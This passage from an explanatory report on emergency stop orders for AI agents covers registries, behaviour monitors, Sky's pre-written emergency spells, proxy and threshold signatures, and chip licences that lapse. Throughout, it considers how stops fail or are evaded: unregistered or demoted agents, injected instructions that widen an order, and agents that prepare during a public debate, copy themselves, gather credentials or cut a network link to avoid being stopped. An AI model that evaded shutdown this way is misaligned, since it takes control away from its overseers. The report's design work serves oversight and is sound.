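It is more useful to know how often agents have any second source of authority. Liu and colleagues found at least one agent with one in 13 of their own 25 set-ups and in 8 of 18 workflows they extracted from other people's open-source applications. They had to leave out another 29 workflows that contained loops.

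Under their rule, orders that a duty officer releases together can also stop agents that no single order would stop. If one order withdraws the scheduling agent's delegation and another withdraws the billing agent's, neither stops anything on its own because the other delegation remains, but together they should stop the email and translation agents. A receiver that works out each order's effect separately and combines the results would stop neither agent. In simulated networks, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of the combinations the researchers tried. Receivers can avoid the error by recalculating who has authority after each order.

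The two proposals suit orders written at different times. Liu and colleagues determine which agents lose their authority, assuming that an agent keeps it while any delegation remains, and leave other systems to deliver the withdrawal. Zhu and Wang also deal with agents that need several permissions at once and with work already under way. Naming the source is more practical for an order signed months ahead, since agents often create delegations while they work, and these cannot be named when the order is signed. Withdrawing a single delegation better suits an order written and signed during the emergency.

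### Lists and behaviour

A registry is a list that an organisation keeps of its AI agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends that each entry include the agent's identifier, owner, model and right to create further agents. The signers could then name "every agent that the registry lists as running model B", and the receiver would consult the registry when the order arrived. The order would therefore cover agents registered after it was signed. Sky, a lending protocol on the Ethereum blockchain, holds emergency orders that rely on registries in this way.

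Such an order misses any AI system that nobody has registered, and there may be many. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) say they believe that most organisations now have staff who use AI agents without approval, but they give no count. They propose a registry that ties each registered AI system to at least one identified person or organisation, and they list how to govern the registry among their open questions.

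An agent's status can also put it outside the order. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) describes a design in which an agent enters the registry as a draft. Software publishes it once its test scores are high enough and demotes it if they later fall too low. An order for "every published agent" would not cover drafts, and a company would probably list a research model like OpenAI's as a draft. Nor would it cover an agent that had just been demoted for behaving badly. Signers should include every status unless they have a reason to leave one out.

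*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that an agent may keep its registration and its trusted connections to other systems after its access is revoked, which makes it a dormant threat. But deleting its registry entry at once would be a mistake, because the next registry-based order would not find the agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* separates "suspended" from "retired", so a receiver can mark an agent as stopped and keep it in the registry.

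An order that identifies its targets through a registry covers whatever the registry lists, whereas a file hash always refers to the same file. Anyone who can edit the registry can therefore change what the order covers without invalidating its signature. Suppose a thief steals an order for "everything the registry lists as a test" and can also edit the registry. By listing all the company's customer deployments as tests, the thief could turn an order that would only have delayed research into one that shuts down every product. An insider could also protect an agent by removing its entry.

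The two revocation schemes offer partial protection. Liu and colleagues have receivers check the result against a signed list of every agent with authority, so nobody can quietly leave one out. Zhu and Wang freeze their list when the cut happens, which prevents later edits. Neither helps if someone with the right to edit the list made a false entry before the emergency.

An order can also define its target by behaviour, for example "any agent that tries to connect to a network outside its approved list". Such an order can cover a system whose name, model and owner nobody knows. The receiver needs a monitor that recognises the behaviour, and the order misses any agent that hides it or hasn't yet shown it. The signers must also have thought of the behaviour in advance. Few people would have described agents leaving messages for one another in a store of software packages, but many could have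 described agents reaching the internet from a closed test.

Even an accurate monitor can stop many innocent agents if most agents are innocent. Suppose 10,000 agents are running and 100 of them are taking part in an attack. A monitor that catches 95% of the attackers and wrongly flags 1% of the others would stop 95 attackers and 99 innocent agents. If whoever runs the monitor made it more sensitive, so that it wrongly flagged 5% of the others, the same signed order would stop 495 innocent agents.

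Outsiders may also be able to widen a behaviour order. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists abnormal activity patterns and detected injections among the reasons to revoke an agent's authority. An injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material an agent will read. If the order targets "any agent that has received an injection", someone who stole it could plant such instructions on a web page that many agents visit, making the order apply to all of them without needing access to the company's systems.

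### Six orders for the same fault

Suppose the example company discovers in April that model B obeys instructions hidden in customers' documents. By May it has repaired two of B's five deployments and moved them from generation 1 to generation 2. Attackers then start exploiting the flaw, and the duty officer wants to stop the other three deployments, one of which launched in March. The sales division authorised all 14 of the company's deployments.

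| Target written in January | Faulty deployments stopped | Healthy deployments stopped | Who can change what it covers after signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two faulty deployments that existed in January, by name | 2 of 3 | 0 | Whoever assigns the names |
| All deployments of model B | 3 of 3 | 2 | Whoever decides what counts as model B |
| Deployments of model B below generation 2 | 3 of 3 | 0 | Whoever assigns generation numbers |
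| Everything the sales division authorised | 3 of 3 | 11 | Whoever can grant authority for the division |
| Everything the registry lists as model B | 3 of 3, if someone registered the new one | 2 | Whoever edits the registry |
| Any deployment that obeys hidden instructions | Only those the monitor has caught | Those the monitor wrongly flags | Whoever adjusts the monitor, and anyone who can plant instructions |

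The generation order fits this fault best because the company had repaired some copies and numbered them correctly. If an intruder had instead taken over the sales division's account and used it to launch agents on all four models, the order naming the division would fit best, because it is the only one of the six written to cover all those agents.

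## Pre-written orders at three widths: the Sky protocol

The lending protocol Sky keeps a library of pre-written emergency orders at several widths, which look up their targets in a registry. Sky's designers faced much the same choice as the signers of an AI stop order, and their working draft, code, audits and votes are all public.

Sky, formerly MakerDAO, consists largely of programs on the Ethereum blockchain. Borrowers lock up one cryptocurrency as collateral and receive another that tracks the dollar. Loans against the same asset can have different terms. Ether, Ethereum's own currency, has three loan types, called ETH-A, ETH-B and ETH-C. If a borrower's collateral loses too much value, a program auctions it. Other programs supply prices and cap the total debt under each loan type.

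To change any of this, engineers write a small program called a spell, and the holders of Sky's voting token elect it. Only one spell has authority at a time, until another wins more support. Most changes then take effect after a delay (48 hours in May 2025), so that holders can react if a malicious spell wins. A few programs skip the delay, but only for specific emergency actions such as halting auctions. A spell that uses these programs is a stop order: the programs receive it, and an election authorizes it instead of a signature.

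### Too slow to write, too rushed to check

MakerDAO's *Maker Protocol Emergency Spells* (2024) explains that a regular spell takes at least eight working days and at least three engineers, because every spell has full access to the system and needs careful review. In an emergency, the engineers aimed to finish within 24 hours. A single close-knit team could barely meet that target, but the work later passed to several teams around the world. Some emergencies also leave less than 24 hours to respond.

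There was also no time for an audit, according to *Streamlining Emergency Spells for MOM Contracts*, the working draft in which the engineering team Dewiz proposed the library. The draft adds that a spell with one simple action takes almost as long to ship as a complicated one. In March 2023, engineers had to cut off two channels through which the protocol lent money to other services. The standard spell would have taken effect only after the delay, so they copied its code and altered it, which the draft compares to open-heart surgery.

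The draft's sample code for freezing three price feeds also contains the kind of mistake that haste can cause. It writes the third name over the second and leaves the third place empty, so an order built from it would not have frozen the second feed. Dewiz warned that nobody had reviewed or tested the code, and a reviewer would probably have spotted the mistake quickly, but an engineer shipping a spell overnight may not have a reviewer with time to check it.

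### Shotguns, fixed lists and factories

An earlier forum post had suggested preparing seven orders in advance. Some were narrow, such as freezing the price feed for ether, and others were broad, such as freezing every price feed or halting every auction. Dewiz called the broad ones "shotgun" orders and saw two ways to write them.

Engineers could list every loan type in the order, but they would have to replace the order whenever Sky added a loan type. Alternatively, the order could look up the loan types in Sky's registry when someone used it, which would include new ones automatically. However, Ethereum limits how much work fits into one block of transactions, so an order with too many targets could fail. Dewiz also objected to shotgun orders because shutting down a whole function of the protocol can have consequences that only an expert can judge.

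A narrow order to stop auctions has to specify a loan type, a level from 0 to 3 that determines which steps of the auction stop, and how long an automatic mechanism stays locked. Dewiz considered it practically impossible to prepare an order for every combination.

The proposed solution was a factory, a program that produces orders. Engineers write the factory once and auditors check it once. In an emergency, someone supplies the target and any other settings, and the factory produces the order without an engineer having to write code. The auditors have already seen all of the order's code except those settings. The factory resembles a template order, except that it produces a program rather than a signed message, and that program has no authority yet.

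Factories have limits too. Someone who understands the protocol must still check that an order came from the factory and names the right target. At the time, the programming language also made it awkward to fit a list of targets into one order, so the emergency of March 2023 would have needed two orders. Token holders could support up to five proposals at once, but few knew this. A factory can also produce only the actions its designers foresaw, so engineers would still have to write some emergency spells by hand. Dewiz concluded that neither ready-made orders nor factories were enough alone and that Sky would probably need both.

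### The library

The library that followed covers six emergency actions, though not every action comes in every width:

| Emergency action | Single order | Group order | All-asset or global order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop new borrowing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Halt collateral auctions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Freeze price feeds | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cut off a direct lending channel | Yes | No | No |
| Halt currency swaps | Yes | No | No |
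| Stop the automatic use of surplus funds | No | No | Yes |

Even the widest of these orders stops only one function, so none is as broad as a generic order for an AI company. MakerDAO lists 28 ready-made orders currently in use, plus factories for making more.

The library at first had nine orders for halting auctions, one per loan type. MakerDAO later replaced them with four: one for the three ether loan types, one for three types backed by a form of bitcoin, one for two backed by staked ether, and one for the remaining type. It gives no reason, but one may be that halting all ether auctions with single orders would take three elected spells, whereas the group order needs one. No current order halts ETH-A alone, but this probably matters little, since a fault in ether's price would affect all three ether loan types.

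MakerDAO also retired 16 single orders for stopping new borrowing and replaced them with five group orders. The group orders cover ten of the 16 loan types and leave out the six labelled RWA, for "real-world assets". The single orders for those six still exist, because retiring an order only removes it from the recommended list. Nobody can alter or delete these programs once they are on the blockchain.

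The nine single orders for price feeds remain. Group versions would add little because each feed belongs to an asset, not a loan type. Freezing ETH-A's feed also freezes the price that ETH-B and ETH-C use. As with the US directive to Anthropic, the order can't affect less than the switch that carries it out.

The all-asset orders go through the loan types in the registry but do not affect all of them. Sky's *Aave Lido Market USDS DDM Parameters Adjustments, ALLOCATOR-SPARK-A DC-IAM Changes* (2024), a package that token holders voted on in November 2024, added the orders to the protocol's official directory. It also had to connect seven loan types to the program that stops borrowing before the orders could affect them. The auction order likewise skips any loan type whose auction program does not accept commands from the emergency program.

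Six months later, in May 2025, Sky (2025) proposed such a loan type, a loan against its own token, and withheld that permission from the emergency program. This caused no harm at launch because the new auctions were switched off. But if Sky later switched them on without granting the permission, the order to halt all auctions would not stop them.

New functions also need new orders. None of the existing orders, however broad, would have stopped SP-BEAM, a new module for changing interest rates. In April 2025, engineers sent auditors an order for halting it, and Sky's *STAR2 Allocation System Updates, Increase GSM Pause Delay* (2025) put that order to a vote at the end of the month.

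### What the auditors found

Preparing the orders early gave auditors time to check them. ChainSecurity's *Code Assessment of the DSS Emergency Spells Smart Contracts* (2025) reports two faults in the first version, which the firm received in September 2024.

One flaw was in the all-asset orders for auctions and price feeds. Each order was supposed to skip any program that didn't support its command and continue with the rest. But the code caught only errors that came with a text message, and an incompatible program would typically return an empty error, which would have made the whole order fail. Since Ethereum undoes a failed transaction completely, a single incompatible program could have kept every auction running.

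ChainSecurity rated this fault low in severity. On its scale, a high-impact fault rates at least medium, however unlikely it is, so the auditors evidently did not consider the impact high. The all-asset orders usually have a function that processes only part of the list, which could have bypassed the incompatible program if someone had identified it. Still, a designer of AI stop orders should probably take such a fault more seriously, because people might discover it only during the emergency. An order that covers more systems is also more likely to include one that makes it fail, so the receiver should handle each target separately.

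The other fault affected the orders for stopping new borrowing. Each order has a check that reports whether its work is already done. The check tested the program that automatically adjusts a loan type's debt cap, but not the cap itself. If someone had temporarily switched off the automatic adjustment, the check could have reported that borrowing had stopped while the cap still allowed it, and someone relying on that report might have left the order unused.

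Engineers corrected both faults in the version they delivered on 24 October, five weeks after the first one and before the November vote. They could not have completed that exchange in a 24-hour emergency.

### Why the orders never expire

An ordinary spell expires if it doesn't win enough support within 30 days. *Streamlining Emergency Spells for MOM Contracts* proposed a longer period for emergency orders and warned that the length of this period would affect security. MakerDAO eventually set the expiry date so far ahead that the orders never expire in practice, and made them reusable.

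This would be reckless for a pre-signed order, but Sky's orders are only pre-written. As ChainSecurity explains, they have no privileges until token holders elect them. There is nothing to steal, because anyone can already read and copy them.

An order that never expires can still go out of date. A group order contains a fixed list of loan types, so if Sky added a new loan type, ETH-D, the existing order for ether would never cover it. The lack of an expiry date makes this easier to overlook, because no one has to reread the order every six months.

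Once an order wins an election, anyone can trigger it repeatedly until another spell takes its place. This does little harm if the order can only halt auctions that holders have just voted to halt. Anyone being able to trigger it matters more for Protego, a tool for cancelling changes that are waiting out the delay. ChainSecurity's *Code Assessment of the Protego Smart Contracts* (2025) describes two ways to use it. Protego can produce a targeted order that cancels one waiting change, identified by its exact code, data and earliest execution time. Or holders can elect Protego itself, which lets anyone cancel any waiting change, including harmless ones. Sky intends this generic mode only for extreme situations.

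Exact names work well in Protego's targeted orders because a malicious change is public for up to two days before it takes effect. People can write the order during that delay instead of guessing the change's name months ahead. An AI company could create a similar delay for planned events, such as a model launch, but not for an agent that is already running.

### What an election costs

An emergency order skips the 48-hour delay, but token holders still have to approve it. Sky's *Legacy Executive Proposals* shows that the spell dated 15 May 2025 passed on the afternoon of 16 May and took effect on 19 May, after the delay and a weekend. An emergency order would have avoided the three-day wait after the vote, but not the day it took to pass. In April 2026, another routine spell passed a day after its date, and Sky recorded about 6.9 billion voting tokens supporting it. An emergency order would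 need more support than the spell that currently holds authority. Holders might vote faster in a crisis, but someone would still have to alert and persuade them.

Sky therefore gives some narrow powers to parties who can use them without a vote. According to Sky's *Security Mechanisms*, the company that supplies prices can freeze a feed itself. New prices take effect after an hour, which gives the company time to block a bad one. In July 2026, Sky's *Atlas Edit Weekly Cycle Proposal* asked holders to exempt some groups that act by joint signature from the standard minimum number of signers. The exemption would cover groups that can only take emergency actions, such as freezing or pausing.

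Elections also depend on the majority to protect the protocol. ChainSecurity assumes in its audits that honest holders control most of the voting power and will vote when needed. Blockworks' *Emergency Sky proposal sparks governance debate* covers a case in which that assumption was controversial. In February 2025, holders quickly approved an emergency package that greatly expanded borrowing against MKR, Sky's older voting token. Supporters called the package necessary for security, while critics thought it made the protocol riskier and questioned the process.

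### The retirement of Emergency Shutdown

Sky once had something much closer to a generic order. Sky's *Emergency Shutdown* describes a module that let MKR holders shut down the whole protocol without winning an election. They had to deposit a set number of tokens, which they lost permanently. The module was meant for critical bugs and for a malicious majority, which an election could not stop.

Its main safeguard against a false stop was therefore the price of using it. A research note from about June 2022, *Setting the Emergency Shutdown Module (ESM) Threshold*, examines whether someone could profit from triggering it. The attacker would borrow MKR and sell it, shut down the protocol, and buy the tokens back after the price had collapsed. If the attacker can borrow B tokens, the price falls from P to p, and the module requires T tokens, the attack pays when

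B × (P − p) > T × P

The note assumes that B is 110,000 and that the price falls from $1,500 to $75. The attacker would then earn $156.75 million on the borrowed tokens, and the attack would be profitable at any threshold below 104,500 tokens. At the threshold of 150,000 then in force, the deposit would cost $225 million, so the attacker would lose $68.25 million. But MakerDAO's *Raise the ESM Minimum Threshold, MKR Vesting* (2022) shows that the threshold had been 100,000 until a few weeks earlier. At that threshold, on the same assumptions, the attacker would have made $6.75 million.

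These assumptions are rough. A fall of 95% is the top of the range given as reasonable in the note, and a smaller fall would make the attack less attractive. But the attacker might also bet against other currencies, and a hostile government might not care about the cost.

According to the note, holders also probably wouldn't use the module in a real emergency, because those who learned of a critical bug would do better to sell their tokens than to destroy them for everyone's benefit. The note suggests considering whether to disable the module by setting the threshold above the total supply, since the module's purpose was unclear and it could be misused.

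The module also needed updating. MakerDAO's *Emergency Spell for Emergency Shutdown Governance Vulnerability* (March 2023) warned that, even after a shutdown, whoever controlled the elections could have altered one program to steal collateral. The proposed fix let the module disconnect that program and two others from the elected authority. Even a shutdown order can therefore miss powers that engineers add after writing it.

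Sky raised the threshold to 500,000 in the November 2024 package and to infinity in the spell that took effect on 19 May 2025, as part of the move from MKR to a new voting token, SKY. Sky now describes system-wide shutdown as a complex feature from a previous era. That description does not mention the attack or the doubts in the 2022 note, so the retirement is weak evidence that Sky judged generic stops too dangerous. Sky also left in place the program that carries out a shutdown. ChainSecurity's *Code Assessment of the Chief Migration Smart Contracts* (2025) calls the program's future use unclear and says an elected spell might still start a shutdown.

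However, the minority can no longer stop a malicious majority. The orders in the library don't replace that power, because every one of them needs the majority's support.

The move to the new token also showed that every order in a library can stop working at once. The receivers now accepted commands only from a new voting system, which would not start until holders had committed 2.4 billion SKY to it. Until then, nobody could elect an emergency order, and the spell that made the switch had also disabled Emergency Shutdown. ChainSecurity had warned that Sky might be unable to react to an emergency during this period and urged holders to move their votes quickly. An AI company that replaces its signing keys could create a similar gap if its receivers drop the old key before the new signers are ready.

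### How far an AI company could copy Sky

The example company could use a factory to keep its orders current between signing meetings. When it launches model D in April, an engineer could produce a pre-written group order for D the same day, without gathering the signers. If D goes wrong in May, the duty officer would have a narrower option than the signed generic order, but would have to find someone to authorise it.

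Sky had an easier job than an AI company would have, because all of Sky's receivers run on one public ledger. Anyone can read an order before voting for it and see afterwards whether it worked. An AI company's receivers run on its own machines and on other companies' clouds, so it would have to test each one and collect proof that each had stopped what it should.

Sky's registry is also more complete than a list of AI agents is likely to be. Token holders vote to add each new loan type, but an employee can start an agent without telling anyone. Sky still had to connect seven loan types before its orders could reach them, so an AI company should expect larger gaps.

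An auction program also cannot resist being stopped. It does not copy itself, collect other people's credentials or read the news. Sky can debate a stop in public for a day without the program preparing for it, but a day's notice could have given the agents that attacked Hugging Face time to prepare.

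## Leaving the target open, or not signing in advance

Sky's factories let someone choose a target during an emergency, but the order has no force until token holders vote for it. With a template order, the signers sign in advance but leave the target open. Someone they trust fills it in later, within limits they have set, and the order is meant to take effect at once. A company could also do without advance signing, either by making signatures quick to obtain in an emergency or by running AI systems that stop unless someone keeps renewing their permission to run.

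### A warrant for the duty officer

In 1996, Mambo, Usuda and Okamoto introduced the proxy signature, which lets one person sign on behalf of another. The simplest way to delegate signing is to hand over the private key. In *Secure Proxy Signature Schemes for Delegation of Signing Rights*, Boldyreva, Palacio and Warinschi (2010) object that this puts the key at more risk and that the signer cannot restrict the helper to certain messages or dates. A duty officer who held the company's signing key could write a generic order at any time.

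A safer method uses a warrant, which is a signed description of the messages the helper may sign. Suppose that in January the example company's root signers, the people who meet every six months to sign its orders, sign this one:

> The holder of the duty officer's key may suspend any one deployment of model B for at most 72 hours. Accept such orders until 30 June 2027.

The warrant also contains the officer's public key. In May, the fifth deployment of model B, which opened in March, starts leaking customers' data. The officer writes "Suspend the fifth deployment of model B for 48 hours", adds a serial number, signs the text with the officer's own private key and sends it with the warrant. The receiver then makes three checks, which follow the scheme that Boldyreva and colleagues analyse:

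1. It uses the root signers' public key to check the signature on the warrant.
2. It uses the officer's public key, which it finds in the warrant, to check the signature on the order.
3. It checks that the order is within the warrant's limits. The order must name a single deployment, that deployment must run model B, the suspension must last no more than 72 hours, and the date must be no later than 30 June.

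For the last check, the receiver needs a record of which model each deployment runs. It also needs its own clock, because the officer could write any date in the order. As with any other stop order, the receiver has to reject serial numbers it has already acted on.

The officer has now stopped one deployment, which did not exist in January, without stopping the other four. The narrowest of the company's 16 original orders that covers this deployment is the group order for B, which would have stopped all five.

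In the obvious version of this scheme, if the officer signs the same sentence as an ordinary message during a drill, anyone with a copy of the warrant could attach it to that message and produce a valid order. Boldyreva and colleagues prevent this by having people label whatever they sign as an ordinary message, a warrant or a message signed under a warrant. An attacker could also move an order from one warrant to another, for instance if the officer works for two companies. To prevent that, the officer includes the root signers' public key in the text of the order. The researchers proved that, with these changes, the scheme is secure as long as the ordinary signatures it relies on are secure. Checking an order takes about twice as long because there are two signatures.

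### What a thief could do with the officer's key

The words "any one deployment" limit what each order covers but not the number of orders. A thief with the officer's key and the warrant could sign five orders, one for each deployment of model B, and do as much damage as with a stolen group order. Receivers accept the group order only once, but a thief with the key could do more damage by signing orders with new serial numbers, suspending the same deployments every 72 hours until the warrant expired or the company told its receivers to reject it.

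How much the thief can do depends on what the receivers remember. Suppose each deployment has its own receiver:

| What the receivers remember | What a thief could do to model B |
|---|---|
| The serial number of each order, which the officer chooses | Suspend all five deployments repeatedly |
| A serial number in the warrant, which each receiver accepts once | Suspend all five deployments once |
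| A serial number in the warrant, which all receivers together accept once | Suspend one deployment once |

Only the last arrangement limits the thief to a single deployment, and it needs a record that all the receivers share. Almashaqbeh and Nitulescu designed a scheme with such a record in *Anonymous, Timed and Revocable Proxy Signatures*. The original signer gives the helper uniquely numbered tokens, each of which can produce one accepted signature. Whoever checks a signature looks for its token's number on a public board, rejects the signature if the number is already there, and otherwise posts the number. The signer can cancel unused tokens at any time by posting their numbers. If the root signers gave the duty officer three tokens, someone who stole all three could stop at most three deployments.

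Almashaqbeh and Nitulescu warn that slow posting to the board might let a dishonest helper use a token several times, and that an attacker who intercepts a signature could invalidate it by posting its number first. For a stop order, this second attack would block a genuine stop. The designer must decide whether a receiver that can't reach the board should still accept orders. If it does, a thief can disconnect it and reuse a token. If it doesn't, an AI agent that has gained control of the network can protect itself by cutting the connection.

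Template orders still require the signers to decide in advance how broad each order is. The warrant for model B can't be used to stop model D, which launches in April. A warrant for "any one deployment of any model" would cover D, but a thief with the officer's key could then shut down the whole company, one deployment at a time. The broad warrant still improves genuine stops, because the duty officer can stop a single deployment and leave the healthy ones running.

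### Blanks in a signed order

In *Sanitizable Signatures*, Ateniese, Chou and colleagues (2005) describe a scheme in which the signer divides a document into blocks and marks some as replaceable. A person chosen by the signer can later change only those blocks without invalidating the signature. One reason they give for allowing this is that the original signer may be unreachable. A stop order could fix the action, dates and serial number and leave the target and duration replaceable.

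To keep the signature valid after a change, the signers use a chameleon hash for the replaceable blocks. This is a kind of digest that the holder of a particular private key can keep the same while changing the text. An early version computes

y^m × g^r

where m is the block's text written as a number, r is a random number, g is a public number, and y = g^x, with x as the duty officer's private key. (The calculation uses remainders after division by a large prime.) To replace m with a new text m′, the officer computes a new random number

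r′ = r + x(m − m′)

which leaves the result unchanged, so the root signers' signature still matches. Without x, nobody can find r′.

This early version would be dangerous in a stop order because anyone who saw both the blank order and a completed one could calculate the officer's key, x = (r′ − r)/(m − m′). Ateniese and colleagues chose a chameleon hash without this weakness. In their tests on an ordinary PC of the time, signing took about 45 milliseconds and checking about 34, so speed would not be an obstacle.

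The basic scheme does not restrict what the officer writes in a blank. Ateniese and colleagues suggest putting a fixed label before the blank, such as "Value (integer in [0, 100])", and relying on whoever checks the signature to enforce the limit. The company could use the labels "Hours (1 to 72)" and "Deployment of model B". Derler and Slamanig (2015), in *Rethinking Privacy for Extended Sanitizable Signatures*, consider a free choice of replacements too powerful for many uses and discuss an extension that limits each block to a set fixed by the signer. A fixed set would suit the number of hours, but for the target it would bring back the problem with exact names, because a set written in January would leave out the deployment that opened in March.

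Every completed version of a blank order carries the same serial number. If each receiver accepts that number once, a thief with the blank order and the officer's key could suspend each of the five deployments once. The bigger drawback is that outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has changed a replaceable block. That is useful when a hospital removes names from medical records, but after a false stop, investigators would want the order itself to show who chose the target. The root signers could prove that the officer changed the text by producing the original. A warrant is the better choice here because every order issued under it carries the officer's signature.

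### Keys that can sign only permitted orders

*Policy-Based Signatures*, by Bellare and Fuchsbauer, describes a scheme in which an authority issues each person a key that can produce valid signatures only on messages a particular policy allows. In the simplest version, which works much like a warrant, the authority makes a new key pair and signs the public key together with the policy, so anyone who checks a signature can read the policy.

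Bellare and Fuchsbauer's main contribution is a signature that proves that someone entitled to sign the message did so, without revealing who it was or what else that person may sign. An attacker who saw a stop order for model B would not learn whether the duty officer could also stop model C. But the company would lose the record of who signed, and the general versions of the scheme are inefficient. A company that wants to hold its duty officers accountable has little reason to accept these drawbacks.

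Their method of passing permission down a hierarchy is more useful. Someone who holds a key for one policy can issue a key for that policy plus a second policy, and messages signed with the new key must satisfy both. The root signers could permit the head of operations to suspend any deployment of B or C, and the head of operations could issue each week's duty officer a key for B alone. Each new key can only narrow the permissions of the key above it, and the root signers don't have to meet whenever the rota changes.

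A policy of this kind is applied to one message at a time, so it cannot count earlier stops. Enforcing a limit of three stops a month would still need a shared record.

### Any three of five

An operator who can sign a stop order after finding out what has gone wrong doesn't need to sign one in advance with the target left blank. Tools for choosing the target at that point already exist. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft lets an operator halt a single request, session or agent, or a whole company account. Ethereum has also reduced its validators' dependence on exit messages signed in advance. However, if one person has the power to stop anything, anyone who steals that person's credentials gains the same power.

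A threshold signature spreads this power over several people. Five holders might each have a share of one private key, and any three of them could sign together, while two could not. A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose the private key is 7. Whoever sets up the system picks a random curve that equals 7 at x = 0, such as f(x) = 7 + 2x + x², and gives the five holders its values at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Any three points determine the curve. The first three holders, for instance, could calculate

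3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7

Someone who has two points learns nothing about the key, because for every possible key there is a curve of this type that passes through both. Real systems use very large numbers and remainders. The holders don't need to reconstruct the key. Each produces part of a signature, and software combines the parts into one signature that the receiver checks as usual.

If each holder is reachable with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance of reaching at least three is

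10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ = 0.991

Requiring fewer holders makes a stop easier to obtain but also helps a thief. The table assumes, purely for illustration, that a thief has a 5% chance of obtaining each share:

| Holders needed out of five | Chance of reaching enough of them | Chance that a thief obtains enough shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.999% | 22.6% |
| 2 | 99.95% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 99.1% | 0.1% |
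| 4 | 91.9% | 0.003% |
| 5 | 59.0% | 0.00003% |

Three looks like a good compromise if absences are independent, but real absences are not. Colleagues sleep at the same hours, take the same public holidays and use the same phone network and company login. The pandemic kept ICANN's keyholders at home all at once. An AI emergency could also make the holders unreachable together, if agents disable the system the company uses to call them.

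Suppose something makes all five holders unreachable at once 5% of the time, and the rest of the time each is reachable with probability 0.947. Each holder is still reachable 90% of the time overall, but the chance of reaching at least three falls from 99.1% to 94.9%. The company would fail to get a signature about six times as often. It can reduce this risk by choosing holders in different time zones and giving them a second way to communicate. Thefts can also have a common cause, such as a flaw in the device all five use to store their shares.

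Getting three signatures also takes longer than reaching three people, because each holder has to understand the emergency and agree to the stop. Some may refuse. Pre-written orders would help, because the holders would then only have to choose one and sign it.

A thief who obtained three shares could sign any order the receivers accept from that key, including a generic one. The company can limit this by combining a threshold signature with a warrant. The root signers would keep their own key locked away and issue the warrant to the five holders as a group, perhaps authorizing orders that each stop one deployment of any model. A thief would still need three shares, and could then stop deployments only one at a time. The holders could stop model D in May without stopping anything else.

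### Permission that runs out

A stop order has to reach its receiver. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet. His design instead makes the chips stop unless they keep receiving permission. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, which work as follows:

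1. The block generates a random number and sends it to whoever authorises the chip's use, probably through the chip's owner.
2. The authoriser signs a licence for that number and sends it back.
3. The block checks the signature and adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation the block permits uses up one unit of the allowance. When none is left, the block stops the part of the chip it controls.

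The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old licence. A pre-signed order can't use this freshness check, which works here because the authoriser keeps signing licences throughout the chip's life. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. To use an unlicensed chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the rest of the chip.

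Renaming a system or leaving it out of a registry doesn't protect it from a stop if it depends on such licences, because a chip without a licence stops whatever it is running. There is also no stop order to steal, and someone who stole the licensing key could use it to keep chips running but not to halt them.

However, anything that interrupts renewal for long enough stops every system that depends on it. An attacker could block the network, or the renewal service could break down. In Petrie's design, the allowance also returns to zero whenever a chip loses power, so after a blackout a whole data centre would need new licences before it could restart. Destroying every copy of the licensing key would disable the chips permanently. An attack on one service could therefore have the same effect as a generic stop order, even though the company no longer keeps one in its safe.

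Longer licences protect against outages and delay genuine stops. Suppose each of a company's systems renews its licence when the old one expires, and the expiry times are spread evenly:

| Length of licence | Average wait before a system stops | Longest wait | Systems stopped by a six-hour outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | All |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours | 25% |
| 72 hours | 36 hours | 72 hours | About 8% |

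Renewing early does not avoid the tradeoff. If systems with 24-hour licences renewed them every hour, they would all survive a 23-hour outage, but every genuine stop would take at least 23 hours. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to give people time to restore communication, with satellite links or even couriers carrying storage devices as a backup. Licences that long would stop the chips far too slowly in an emergency like the attack on Hugging Face, unless the company also had another way to stop them.

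Petrie recommends requiring several parties to cooperate to use the licensing key, and giving each batch of chips its own key. Separate keys limit how many chips a thief could keep running. If each batch also had its own renewal service, a breakdown would stop only that batch. The designer would again have to choose between broad and narrow groups, and do so before the chips left the factory, because Petrie's design builds the public keys into the circuit.

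### Lapsing licences in 2026

The best-known proposal of this kind is *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS. It describes a security module on each data-centre AI chip that would block the chip unless it had up-to-date software and, where required, a current operating licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. CNAS found that chips on sale already had much of the necessary technology, but that it would need hardening against determined attackers, which CNAS estimated would take leading firms between 18 months and four years.

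Nearly three years later, this is still a proposal. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) gave hardware mechanisms for restricting AI chips a preliminary readiness rating of low, which they use for technology that lacks working prototypes or has important details undecided. Petrie's design followed two months later but exists only on paper. In September 2026, Axios still described the CNAS licence as a proposal and repeated that existing technology would need hardening.

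The Chip Security Act, the US bill closest to passing, would require a way to check whether exported AI chips have gone to forbidden destinations. This could involve inspections, company statements or signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements potentially infeasible, but Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. The committee version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), allows up to a year after enactment before the requirement applies. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that in early December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval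 was still needed agreed to include the bill in the annual defence legislation, which Congress had not yet passed.

Even if the Chip Security Act passes, it will not create licences that lapse. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause under which the bill must not be read as requiring a kill switch or any other mechanism that hinders a chip's operation. The Center calls this a ban on kill switches, but the quoted words only mean that the act does not require one.

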